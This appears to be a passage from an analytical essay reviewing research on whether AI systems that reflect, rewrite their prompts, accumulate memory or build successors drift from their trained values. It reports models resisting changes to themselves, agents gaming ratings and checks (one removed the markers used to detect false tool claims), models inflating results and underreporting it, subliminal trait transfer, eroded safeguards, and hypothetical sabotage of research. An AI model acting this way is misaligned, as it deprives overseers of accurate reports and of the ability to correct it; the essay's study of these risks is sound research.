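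The results support the first half of premise 3, that thinking can change the values a model expresses. They count somewhat against the second half, that training doesn't determine where that thinking leads, because the shifts were partly regular and depended on how developers had trained the model. But the models were reasoning about survey questions, not about whether to keep their values.

A change in stated values might also never reach behavior. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, studied this gap using 4,941 situations in which somebody asks for advice. A model first stated whether the advice should encourage, discourage or stay neutral on each of the ten values. It then gave the advice, once directly and once after four steps of written reasoning. An AI judge scored which values the advice actually promoted. The distance between words and deeds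 was

D = (|v₁ − a₁| + |v₂ − a₂| + … + |v₁₀ − a₁₀|) / 20

where v is the model's stated position on a value, a is the position its advice took, and each is −1, 0 or 1. GPT-4o's average distance was 0.1685 without reasoning and 0.1785 with it. Multiplying by 20 gives 3.37 and 3.57 steps of disagreement per conversation, so reasoning added about one step in every five conversations.

The effect is small, but it recurred. On 500 of the situations, a separate measure of agreement also fell when GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B reasoned, though it rose for Gemini-3-Flash.

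Rakshit and colleagues traced part of the gap to values that GPT-4o raised in its reasoning but left out of its advice, especially stimulation, power and achievement. So the shift toward achievement that Zhang and colleagues measured might disappear before it affected a user. When other AI agents corrected GPT-4o's reasoning, the distance fell only from 0.175 to 0.166 after two rounds. Correcting the finished advice instead reduced it from 0.168 to 0.108.

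This is a problem for premise 3, because a system could reach a new view of its values through reasoning and still act much as before. The result may not hold for current systems. GPT-4o was prompted to reason in four steps, and models trained to reason at length may follow their own conclusions more closely.

### Models that write their own system prompts

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) is the most direct test of what models do when they can change themselves. Each run began with an empty system prompt. The model drafted a new prompt, tested it by talking to a copy of itself that used the draft, and wrote down what it found. It could then commit the draft, discard it, or declare convergence, meaning it saw no benefit in further changes. After a commit, the process started again from the new prompt, with a handover note from the previous round.

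Stroganov ran six models in three modes. In freedom mode, the model had no assigned goal and could choose to do nothing. In happiness mode, its task was to create a happier version of itself. In improvement mode, its task was to create a better version of itself, and it could decide what "better" meant. Each model ran three times in each mode, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations. Runs normally ended after 20 revisions unless the model stopped sooner.

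| Model | Freedom | Happiness | Improvement | Runs that converged | Drafts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 100% | 68.2% |
| Grok-4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 67% | 18.1% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 44% | 15.8% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 22% | 43.8% |
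| GPT-4o | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 11% | 3.6% |

Stroganov concludes that the model mattered more than the mode. This is clearly true of the Claude models and GPT-4o, but for Grok-4 and GPT-5.1 the mode almost entirely determined the outcome. Each cell had only three runs, so one different outcome would change a cell's result by 33 percentage points. A technical limit also cut off Grok-4's improvement runs at revision 18 or 19.

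Claude Opus 4.5 stopped within three revisions in eight of its nine runs, usually because its tests had found no clear fault. GPT-4o hardly ever found a reason to stop. Stroganov let one of its improvement runs continue to revision 101 without converging. The prompt stayed at around 200 to 300 words while the wording kept changing. Revision 50 kept the eight sections of revision 49 but replaced "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic," which GPT-4o described in its note as a significant improvement.

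To check whether such edits had any effect, Stroganov had the models answer their own test questions again under the old and new prompts. The same model then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced it, and picked again with the order reversed. In all 20 comparisons for GPT-4o, its choice changed with the order, so it could not reliably tell the answers apart. GPT-5.1 preferred the answer from the older prompt in 8 of 18 comparisons and the answer from the newer one in 3. Opus preferred the answer from the newer prompt in 7 of 10, but 5 of those 7 compared the first prompt it wrote with the empty prompt it had replaced.

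Unlike the realistic agent in Everitt and colleagues' theorem, these models mostly did not know what each edit would do. None of their notes on improvement mentioned that a difference between two test conversations might be due to chance.

#### What stayed the same

The values in the prompts were more stable than the wording. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared as a value in at least five of every model's nine runs, generally from the first prompt. GPT-4o kept these shared terms past 100 revisions. Stroganov searched the 134 prompts from freedom mode for terms such as "domination" and "power-seek," and found none.

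Stability had limits, however. In 22 of the 54 runs, a revision dropped all of an earlier prompt's words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. In one happiness-mode run, Claude Sonnet cut its prompt from 269 words to eight, removing any mention of helpfulness: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together."

The models' descriptions of their role changed more. On average, 99% of the prompts from improvement mode mentioned the user, compared with 31% of those from happiness mode. In one happiness run, GPT-4o described itself as an AI in its early prompts but had removed every reference to being one by revision 10. A short instruction turned a prompt about serving people into one about the model's own contentment. If an aligned system's good behavior depends on seeing itself as someone's assistant, this change is more worrying than the survival of the word "honesty"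 is reassuring.

#### Comparison with the original models

Stroganov also tested where the values came from. He asked each original model three neutral questions about what it cared about, without giving it any prompt it had written. He checked which of 14 groups of value words appeared in its answers and in the final prompts from its runs. He measured the overlap between two texts as the number of groups they share divided by the number that appear in either. If one text mentions honesty, care and growth and another mentions honesty, care and safety, they share two of four groups, for an overlap of 0.5.

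For all five models still available, the final prompts overlapped more with the model's own original answers than with the other models' original answers. The difference was 0.17 for GPT-4o, 0.15 for Opus, 0.07 for both Sonnet and GPT-5.1, and 0.03 for Grok-4. Large differences are unlikely on this measure because an original model typically mentions 11 to 13 of the 14 groups.

Another comparison, similar to the test of the strongest claim about reflective systems, examined whether copies of one model end up as far apart as different models do. Final prompts by the same model overlapped by 0.59 on average, and those by different models by 0.48. When Stroganov shuffled the model labels 5,000 times, pairs labeled as the same model averaged only 0.49, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. Claude Sonnet was an exception, because its final prompts overlapped with one another by only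 0.28, less than the average for different models. This was partly because some were too short to name many values.

So the models mostly wrote down values they already had, which counts against a strong form of premise 3. But a forecast based on this result would start from the finished model's answers rather than its training. Nobody predicted GPT-4o's final prompts from its training data. The original models may also have had hidden instructions from their providers, which could explain some of the differences between them.

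The weights stayed fixed throughout, so the same network wrote, tested and judged every revision, and it is unsurprising that the results resembled it. A system that altered its weights would also change how it judged its next revision. The study measured the wording of the prompts, not whether a model became more or less honest when it used them. GPT-4o kept rewording its prompt without any visible effect on its answers, and a model's behavior could equally change while the word "honesty" stays in its prompt. The experiment therefore tests premise 4 only for lasting changes to standing instructions.

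### Which changes a model refuses

A system's resistance to particular changes may come from training. Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, fine-tuned five open-weight models on statements about what the word "I" refers to. Different versions of each model learned that "I" meant the weights, the running process, the model family, a goal or a set of preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 short exchanges, from which the researchers had removed any mention of wants, intentions or value judgments.

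They then proposed changes that would each end one of these five things and leave the others alone. The models became more likely to reject the change that would end whatever they had learned to identify with. Refusals rose by 52 percentage points for the running process, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and 8 for the goal. Resistance to the other changes fell more often than it rose.

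This complicates Omohundro's prediction that almost any advanced system will protect its goals. What these models protected depended on a small set of training examples, and someone who had read them could have predicted it. The figure for goals may be low only because the models often refused to have their goals replaced even before the training. Each test was also a single hypothetical question, and the models had no control over their own weights.

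*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares models that reached similar preferences through different training. Researchers then tried to make the models reverse those preferences, for example by telling them to disregard earlier instructions. How easily a model's preference could be reversed without changing its weights depended largely on what it had preferred after the first stage of training, even when later stages had changed that preference. Two models could therefore show the same preference in a test but differ in how firmly they held it, and their training history would reveal the difference. If reflection affects preferences in a similar way, a science of training could help predict the result, though none of the methods tested was reflection.

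### Drift through memory and tools

Agents can also change in lasting ways as a side effect of their work. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software problems and store the strategies it learned. Before this, the agent refused 99.4% of harmful coding requests. With the same weights and access to the stored strategies, it refused 54.4%, and the share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

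In another experiment, a simulated customer-service agent saved a record of its past conversations. It behaved safely until about round 60, then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. This looks like the kind of accident that Yudkowsky and Soares expect to matter, in which one early experience sets the direction of everything after it. But this is a single simulated case, and the agent learned a bad shortcut to a good rating without reconsidering what it valued.

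Warning the coding agent that its memories were for reference only, and that it must decide for itself, raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. This reversed little more than a quarter of the drop in refusals. The comparison doesn't show how much of that drop came from the content of the memories and how much from adding a lot of text about coding.

Agents that built and reused their own tools acted unsafely in 65.5% of test cases on average, often because a tool had a security flaw. Shao and colleagues give no comparable figure for agents without such tools, so this may reflect ordinary carelessness more than drift. An automated search for better ways to organize a coding system's work produced a clearer change. The system it chose generated three answers and combined them, and refusals fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to favor more detailed answers, which are usually worse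 when the request is harmful.

Changes in an agent's inputs can increase its unsafe behavior over time, even if the agent itself stays the same. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), an agent that handled a stream of emails committed more violations over time, but so did an agent with no memory, because the emails had changed. Studies of drift need a comparison with a memoryless agent like this one, or the same test before and after, as in the coding experiment.

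Undoing such a change may be difficult, even when the agent's instructions are visible. *Layered Mutability* (2026) describes a small test in which GPT-4.1-mini's self-description changed from careful and aware of uncertainty to brief and decisive. After the agent had built up memories under the new description, the experimenter restored the original, but the agent stayed more decisive than it had been at the start. A developer who checked only the system prompt would have thought the agent was back to normal.

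These studies are good evidence for one part of premise 4, that lasting changes outside the weights can greatly alter what a system does. They also support the moderate conclusion that training and later events together determine behavior. They provide much less evidence about premise 3, because none of these agents changed by examining its goals.

### Changing the weights

Changes to a model's weights could have deeper effects. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) trained open-weight models to imitate the answers the models would give if a harmless remark, such as "Excellent," were added to the question. They then repeated the process with each updated model as its own teacher. The training questions were harmful requests that the models at first refused or answered safely. Over many rounds, the models'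 safeguards wore away, and one model's compliance with a separate set of harmful requests rose from 31% to 97%.

The model supplied the answers here, but gradient descent made the changes, so deep learning science can still be applied to the process. For example, the researchers calculated how a training step on each harmless question would affect the model's refusals. This let them find harmless questions that caused the problem, although training on randomly chosen ones did not. They suggest using the same method to screen training data.

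None of these experiments let a model choose lasting changes to its own weights. Stroganov's models chose their changes but could not change their weights, while the models that Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained did not choose their training. A study could combine the two approaches by letting a model write the training examples for its next version and decide when to stop. A control group would train on examples written by a different model, and researchers would test both groups' behavior after every round.

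These experiments also did not test long reflection on top-level goals. In Stroganov's longest run, GPT-4o made 101 revisions, which mostly changed adjectives. None of the studies gave a model weeks to work out its ultimate goals, with a record of its conclusions to build on, and then put it in charge of anything. None included a question like the hospital assistant's, about whether a patient's consent matters in itself or only as a way to prevent harm.

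The experiments also did not test the systems that the argument is about. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, and none was superhuman in every domain. If Lucassen and colleagues are right that more capable models are quicker to make their preferences consistent, the untested systems are the most likely to revise their goals. But a comparison of GPT-3.5-turbo with GPT-4 is weak evidence for that prediction.

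## AI systems that build their successors

Premise 4 covers changes a system makes to its successors as well as to itself. An AI could shape a successor in three ways. It could run an ordinary training process and choose the data and rewards, invent a new method of learning, or write the successor directly by editing code or weights.

If an AI builds its successor by ordinary training, the successor is still a neural network shaped by gradient descent. A researcher who knew the data and the loss could predict its behavior as well as that of any other network. But the AI would have chosen the data and the loss, so the researcher would also have to predict those choices. The AI is a trained network too, though it would probably be making the choices in a situation unlike anything in its training.

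### How much of AI development AI already does

AI systems already make some of the choices that shape their successors. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that language models now write synthetic training data, filter the text that new models learn from, label preferences and judge outputs.

In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark report that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from a few percent before February 2025. The typical engineer there merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. They say the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it is measured in lines of code.

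Claude does best when someone else has set the goal. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code run about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup.

Another experiment is more relevant to successors because it was about how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and the scoring rubric, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

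People are still better at deciding what to try. Anthropic collected 129 moments when a researcher had made a poor choice and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude judge preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

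OpenAI's figures from November are also mixed. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. The company says humans are still central to the work.

These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much it decides. An AI that writes code to filter a training set makes many small decisions, and Favaro and Clark report that human code review has become a bottleneck. But a person still decided what the new model was for. None of these accounts describes an AI using a training run to make its conclusions about its own goals permanent, as in premise 4.

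Clark put the chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported. OpenAI has acknowledged that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely with aligned systems, according to Fortune (2026). Favaro and Clark think that models might prove aligned enough to solve the remaining problems themselves, or that today's rare misbehavior might compound as each model builds the next. The outcome depends partly on what a successor inherits.

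### What a successor inherits

A successor can inherit traits that nobody can see in its training data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of random-looking numbers. They threw out any answer that contained anything besides numbers, then trained a "student," a copy of the same original model, on the rest. The student began to name the owl as its favorite animal. Misalignment could pass from teacher to student in the same way.

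Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain this. A simplified version takes only two lines. Let θ₀ be the weights from which both models start and θ_T the teacher's weights after a small change. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on some input change as its weights change. If the student takes one small gradient step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, measured by squared error, its weights move by about

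Δθ = η JᵀJ(θ_T − θ₀)

To see whether this step goes toward the teacher, multiply it by the direction from θ₀ to θ_T:

(θ_T − θ₀) · Δθ = η ‖J(θ_T − θ₀)‖²

A squared length can't be negative, so the student's training step never points away from the teacher, whatever the input. Training the student to imitate the teacher's numbers therefore tends to make it more like the teacher in general. The result doesn't guarantee that any particular trait will transfer, and the argument fails if the models start from different weights.

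In 2026, researchers disagreed about when subliminal learning occurs. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The rank of the addition sets how many independent directions the change can take. They found that traits passed on best at intermediate ranks and did not pass on when all the weights were trained. The effect also depended on context. One student model was trained on numbers generated by a teacher model with a preference for wolves. When the test used the same system prompt as training, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50.4% of its answers, compared with 8.9% before training. With no system prompt in the test, it mentioned them in about 13%.

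Feng and colleagues found a different pattern after tuning the size of the training steps separately for each rank. After training on 25,800 sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a fully fine-tuned student named the cat as its favorite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with a rank-1 addition. Penalizing large weight changes and using more distinct training examples also strengthened the effect. These are all forms of regularization, which limits how freely a model can fit its data and so favors simple solutions. Feng and colleagues suggest that simpler solutions express the hidden preference more strongly. If so, subliminal learning results partly from inductive bias, and a developer who restrained fine-tuning to keep a model close to its original character could make the problem worse.

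Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested how much the teacher and student models need to have in common. They did many training runs with small Pythia models and counted those in which the student's preference for the teacher's animal rose above that of every comparison student. The last column gives the median rise among those runs, in percentage points.

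| Teacher and student | Runs above every comparison student | Median rise |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |

Some transfer occurred even between models with different architectures, so shared starting weights are not necessary, but they make a great difference. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, similarly found that a trait's signals carried over between two sibling models but not between model families. When the student instead learns from the probabilities the teacher gives to every possible next word, Tang and colleagues found no consistent benefit from using the same model for both. Developers increasingly use this method, so changing the base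 model may not reliably stop a student from inheriting its teacher's traits.

Inheritance ties a successor to its predecessor's training, even when the transfer is unintended, and it follows regularities that researchers can measure. Tang and colleagues paired teachers and students from different stages of pretraining. They multiplied one number for the teacher by another for the student, with a correction for how close the stages were, and the result accounted for 90–97% of the variation in transfer among held-out pairs.

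But testing a predecessor's behavior may not be enough to predict its successor's. Tang and colleagues trained teacher models on documents that expressed a preference for bears. Teachers trained with the preference at the start of each document came to prefer bears about as strongly as those trained with it at the end, but passed on much less of the preference to their students. Predicting a student's preference would therefore require knowing how the teacher had learned the preference as well as how strong it was.

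A preference for bears is much simpler than a goal, and most of these experiments used small models. It would be much more serious if the hospital assistant generated nursing rosters to train its next version, and that version picked up its interpretation of "harmless" from them. Nobody has shown that such a complex disposition can pass through unrelated data. Feng and colleagues suspect that the right amount of regularization for transfer depends on how complex the trait is, but their experiments on this are preliminary.

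### Inventing a new way to learn

A new learning method might change less than it seems. If it still adjusts weights by gradient descent, many existing findings will hold, and researchers will mainly need to study its new loss or source of data. If it doesn't use gradient descent, the old measurements may be useless, but researchers would still have to ask which solutions the method tends to find among those that fit the data, since every learner needs an inductive bias.

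AI systems are not yet good at inventing new training methods. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave the models Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time each to develop a new technique for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a technique that people had published but the models had never seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's achieved at most 35% of the human technique's gains, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Those gains seemed to come from copying older methods.

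Newer models still failed to match the published technique, even though their training data probably included it, so the difficulty lay in carrying out ideas as well as coming up with them. This result comes from a single task, and Owen and Bye say that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

The models also wrote misleading reports. Both reran nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. An AI that reported on a successor's alignment in this way would give its developers false evidence about the system they were about to deploy.

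Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) describes a much larger break with current methods. Byrnes expects a future "brain-like" AI that uses the same learning methods as human brains. He counts it as machine learning, but thinks it will resemble MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned games through planning and trial and error, more than a language model. People could well invent it before an AI does, but whoever invents it, a new method like this could undermine predictions about an AI's goals.

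Byrnes thinks that when a current language model writes part of a skillful plan, 99% of the explanation is that people would write the same thing in similar circumstances. Pretraining turns the observation that the next letter is "a" directly into a tendency to write "a." He illustrates this with invented odds that a model will correctly prove a difficult theorem: 10⁻⁵⁰ with random weights, 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Pretraining accounts for 47 of the roughly 49.5 tenfold improvements. The model acquires human-like desires and habits along with the human-like behavior, so Byrnes thinks a kind answer from it is usually not a cover for a scheme.

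Brains turn observation into behavior less directly. If you see someone queue and get ice cream, you learn how to get it, but this doesn't make you join the queue unless you want some. People also have innate drives to fit in and to care about others. A brain-like AI would have only the drives its reward function produced, and programmers would have to write that function. Byrnes thinks nobody knows what to write. A reward for behavior that looks good can't distinguish "don't do bad things" from "don't get caught doing bad things," and he expects the AI to learn the second.

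If Byrnes is right, findings about how models get their character from human text would hardly apply to a brain-like AI, and findings about how rewards shape goals, such as the experiment with keys and boxes, would matter more. Researchers would also have no finished network to study, because the system would keep changing its weights as it worked. They would need a theory of how it learns over months or years, which is still a theory of training dynamics.

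With continual learning, the reward function can correct the system as soon as it does something new, so most of its mistakes about what to value will not last. Byrnes makes an exception for actions that nobody can undo, such as creating another AI. A bad decision about a successor could therefore go uncorrected.

Byrnes's claim that language models owe nearly everything to imitation is a guess, and he expects it to become less true as developers do more reinforcement learning. Using only existing training methods, an AI could weaken the influence of human text on its successor by training it mainly to get results on checkable tasks. Byrnes is still more hopeful than Yudkowsky, partly because he thinks programmers will choose a brain-like AI's innate drives directly, whereas evolution could reach human behavior only through drives it had first evolved. But if an AI designs the next system,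 the AI will choose that system's drives.

### Editing code and weights

An AI can also write part of its successor without any training. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this. The system is named after the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are hard to find in practice, even apart from the Löbian obstacle, so the newer system tests its changes instead.

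The system starts with one coding agent, a language model plus the code that gives it tools, instructions and steps to follow. The agent studies records of tasks it has failed, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new version on programming tasks and, if it still works, adds it to an archive. Later rounds can start from any agent in the archive, so a weak version can be the ancestor of a strong one, though the system favors agents with high scores and few descendants.

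After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, had risen from 20% to 50%. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The useful changes included better tools for editing files and a step that generated several solutions and compared them. These changes also helped when the researchers switched the agent to a different language model.

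The language model's weights stayed fixed throughout, so findings about its training still applied both when it wrote the edits and when it ran inside the edited code. But no one could have predicted the final agent's score from those findings without an account of the search, since the same weights scored 20% in one program and 50% in another. The search has its own inductive bias, because it keeps whatever scores well on the tests. In one side experiment, the researchers asked the system to stop agents from claiming to have used tools they had not used. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers relied on to detect such claims.

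Direct edits to weights would be harder, because a goal may be spread over billions of them. Simple preferences may be an exception. Nief and colleagues found that at ranks below 64, a single direction in the LoRA addition accounted for most of the student model's new preference for an animal. An AI that could find such a direction could strengthen or remove the preference without further training. Findings about gradient descent would still describe the parts of the network that the AI left unedited. They would be a poor guide to a heavily edited network, because gradient descent might never have produced that combination of weights.

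If an AI wrote its successor entirely by hand, for instance as a search program, those findings would apply only to the author, not to the successor. A researcher could still try to predict what the author would write, but would need another science to predict what the program would do.

### Whether an AI would want a successor

The law professor Peter Salib argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that an AI able to build a better version of itself might decline to. If people have reason to fear AI systems more capable than themselves, he says, then an AI has the same reason to fear a more capable successor, which may have different goals and the power to pursue them.

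In his main example, developers reward an AI for making paper clips, but it learns to value bending metal, which is how it makes them. It then trains a more capable AI with the same reward. The new AI discovers that casting clips is faster, and learns to value casting. This is an improvement by the developers' measure, but to the first AI, the new one wastes metal. Although the first AI could copy the reward function exactly, it couldn't copy its real goal because it can't read its own weights. Even an exact duplicate could be a rival if the first AI's goal was to maximize the amount of metal it bends itself.

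Whether an AI would hold back depends on whether it can recognize this danger, improve AI, and align the improved version. Salib thinks AIs will gain these abilities in that order, since most people can understand the danger, few can improve AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at around human ability, "at least if AIs have their way," until somebody solves alignment. AI systems might sabotage human research to prevent improvements, for example by adding bugs.

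Favaro and Clark write that they have not yet seen progress level off in any capability they can measure. This is a weak test of Salib's argument, because Claude improves AI at people's request, and people may not be giving it a choice. But Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, which makes widespread sabotage unlikely.

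A larger problem is that an AI might take the risk knowingly. Suppose it has a chance q of achieving its goal alone, its successor would have a chance s, and the successor will share the goal with probability p. If a successor with any other goal would leave it with nothing, the AI does better by building one whenever

p × s > q

With s at 0.9, an AI with a 60% chance of success alone should build a successor only if it is at least two-thirds sure that the successor will share its goal. An AI with only a 5% chance should build one if the chance of a shared goal is better than about one in 18. A system that expects its developers to replace it soon may be closer to the second case. Salib's argument therefore works best for AIs that are already likely to achieve their goals on their own.

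Subliminal learning is another difficulty for Salib's argument, because it suggests that an AI could pass on a trait without being able to identify it. The AI could train a copy of its own base model on its outputs, whereas people have no equivalent way to pass on their values. This wouldn't be enough if the successor needed a new design, since training on number sequences transferred traits much more weakly between different models. It also wouldn't be enough if the goal was more complex than the love of owls transferred in the experiments.

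If Salib is right, premise 4 fails for many systems because they could make lasting changes through successors but would choose not to. Their original training would therefore remain a good guide to them. This restraint depends on nobody knowing how to predict the goals that training will produce. If researchers solved that problem for human developers, they would also solve it for the AI systems, which would then lose their main reason to hold back.

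## The reply that reflection runs on trained circuitry

Premise 5 is that deep learning science predicts only what gradient descent directly produces. The main reply is that a system can reflect only by running its network, which gradient descent built. Suppose the hospital assistant asks itself why it wanted patients' consent, and answers that patients usually know best what will hurt them. Its weights determined that it asked this question rather than another and that it accepted this answer, and they will determine whether it stops there or keeps asking. Training produced these dispositions, just as it produced the assistant's grammar.

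If reflection runs on trained circuitry, inductive bias still matters after reflection begins. Two networks could fit the same data equally well but find different arguments persuasive, and the training method's bias affects which one a developer gets. Reflection would then be another kind of out-of-distribution behavior for the science to predict.

The reply also applies to later self-modifications. Trained circuitry selects the first edit, the edited system selects the second, and so on. But other influences also affect each step. The weights contain no record of who will fall next winter, for example, so a forecaster would need to know what the assistant will learn as well as how it will respond.

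Some of the best-known critics of current alignment methods accept this reply's starting point. In *No Universally Compelling Arguments*, Yudkowsky (2007) denied that any argument must persuade every possible mind. He held that a mind has no core of reasonableness apart from its physical workings, and that someone could always modify a system to reject an argument it now accepts. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that an AI's preferences about changing itself "must come from the entity's current brain." They use this point against the hope that a clever enough AI will reason its way to human values. It also counts against the idea that reflection frees a system from its training, because the system has no neutral faculty of reason to reflect with. Whether anyone can trace the effects of training through a long reflection remains in dispute.

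### Shard theory

Shard theory, whose main proponents include Alex Turner and Quintin Pope, describes in detail how trained values might steer reflection. Filan (2023), introducing an interview with Pope, asked whether superhuman AI will look like a ruthless, coherent optimizer or a "mishmash of contextually activated desires." Shard theory starts from the second picture. A shard is a learned influence on decisions that becomes active in certain contexts, such as a desire for pretzels that appears only near a bag of them.

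In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Turner (2022) tells a story in which developers train an AI to make diamonds, a goal that avoids the complexity of human values. The story counts as a success even though the AI kills everyone, because the test is whether the AI goes on to make real diamonds instead of pursuing some proxy for them.

The network first learns about the world, including the concept of a diamond, from a large body of data, and then learns to imitate people's movements. Next, reinforcement learning rewards it for going near diamonds. The developers sometimes replace the diamond with another object and penalize the network for approaching it, so the updates favor the simple rule of approaching a diamond when one is nearby. Later tasks include chess and difficult mazes, and each ends near a diamond. Every reward therefore strengthens the diamond shard, while a shard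 for winning games grows only during games. The network also acquires shards for seeking power and obtaining reward, and a weak one for human approval.

In this story, training also makes the AI reflective. The network is still learning to predict its observations, which depend partly on its own actions. Someone who didn't know about their weakness for pretzels would wrongly predict that they would walk past the bag without eating any. Likewise, the network has to learn how its shards respond to different situations, and later how training changes them. This gives premise 2 a cause within ordinary training.

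Once the AI understands how its values change, it rejects plans that would make it care less about diamonds. Turner applies Omohundro's argument here to a mixture of influences instead of a single utility function. The AI now has its own alignment problem, because more training might strengthen its power-seeking shard, or a new situation might activate that shard more than the diamond one. It could set tripwires that restore an earlier version of itself if its values drift.

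Turner calls the last stage a values handshake. The AI might notice that it stops to look at nearby diamonds and so misses a brief chance to acquire 100 more elsewhere. If it acquired the distant ones first, it would end up with more diamonds and could still look at the nearby ones afterward. It rewrites itself to remove such inconsistencies until it has a stable utility function that gives diamonds a lot of weight.

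Turner expects many details of the story to turn out wrong and lists several open questions. Humans, the only known general intelligences, are evidence for shard theory, but neural networks have different inductive biases. The AI's picture of itself may also change. If it thought it was a robot and then discovers it runs on a server farm, it's unclear what being "near" a diamond would mean to it.

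### Which values survive reflection

Soares replied in *contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that the result depends very sensitively on how the AI resolves its internal conflicts. Most people could probably not bring themselves to kill 100,000 others one after another, yet some could drop a nuclear bomb. On reflection, they might decide to care about distant people as much as those in front of them, or to care about everyone only as much as they now care about people in the abstract. The stronger feeling may not prevail, either. Someone who greatly enjoys mocking a rival group and feels only faint unease about it may still decide to act on the unease.

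Turner answered that, to survive, a shard must be active in many contexts, including during reflection, and not just strong in one. The enjoyment of mockery might disappear because it conflicts with powerful values, such as kindness, that are active when the person reflects. A strong diamond shard is more likely to survive, since it would weigh against any new utility function that led to no diamonds. Turner called Soares's worry "live and legit" but denied that the process was incomprehensible.

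A participant in the same discussion proposed a less reassuring rule. Reflection might mostly extend the one or few shards most closely tied to the reasoning behind it. Shards for doing science or seeking power would then have an advantage, because planning uses them constantly. The participant compared an urge to eat ice cream with a belief that eating ice cream is morally valuable. People have the urge but not the belief, and on reflection they treat the urge as a quirk to plan around. A model's safety training might produce something closer to an urge than to a moral belief.

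Under this rule, the hospital assistant's reluctance to restrain patients might be strong in every test and still disappear on reflection, because the assistant's planning never used it. A developer who measured only how strong the reluctance was would wrongly predict that it would last. But the rule is still a claim about what training produces, and with good enough tools for reading networks, a developer could check how closely a value connects to the network's planning.

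Another participant thought developers should treat self-reflection as "a context like any other." They could put the system in training situations that make it reflect, then reward it for reaching the desired conclusion. The open question would be how much training in mazes affects what the system values when it reflects. Researchers can test this version of the reply, but it also shows where the reply is weakest. Rewarding a conclusion teaches a system to state it, and one reader worried that the agents that seemed better would only be better at lying. Training episodes are also much shorter than the months of thought the objection is about.

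### Values that came from somewhere else

The essay *On the incoherence of pure self-creation* considers whether a system that learned where its values came from would have a reason to discard them, as people sometimes assume. It begins with Claude's response to a question about a document describing the character its developers wanted it to have. Claude said its values seemed to match the document, but it couldn't tell whether its endorsement of them was itself a product of training.

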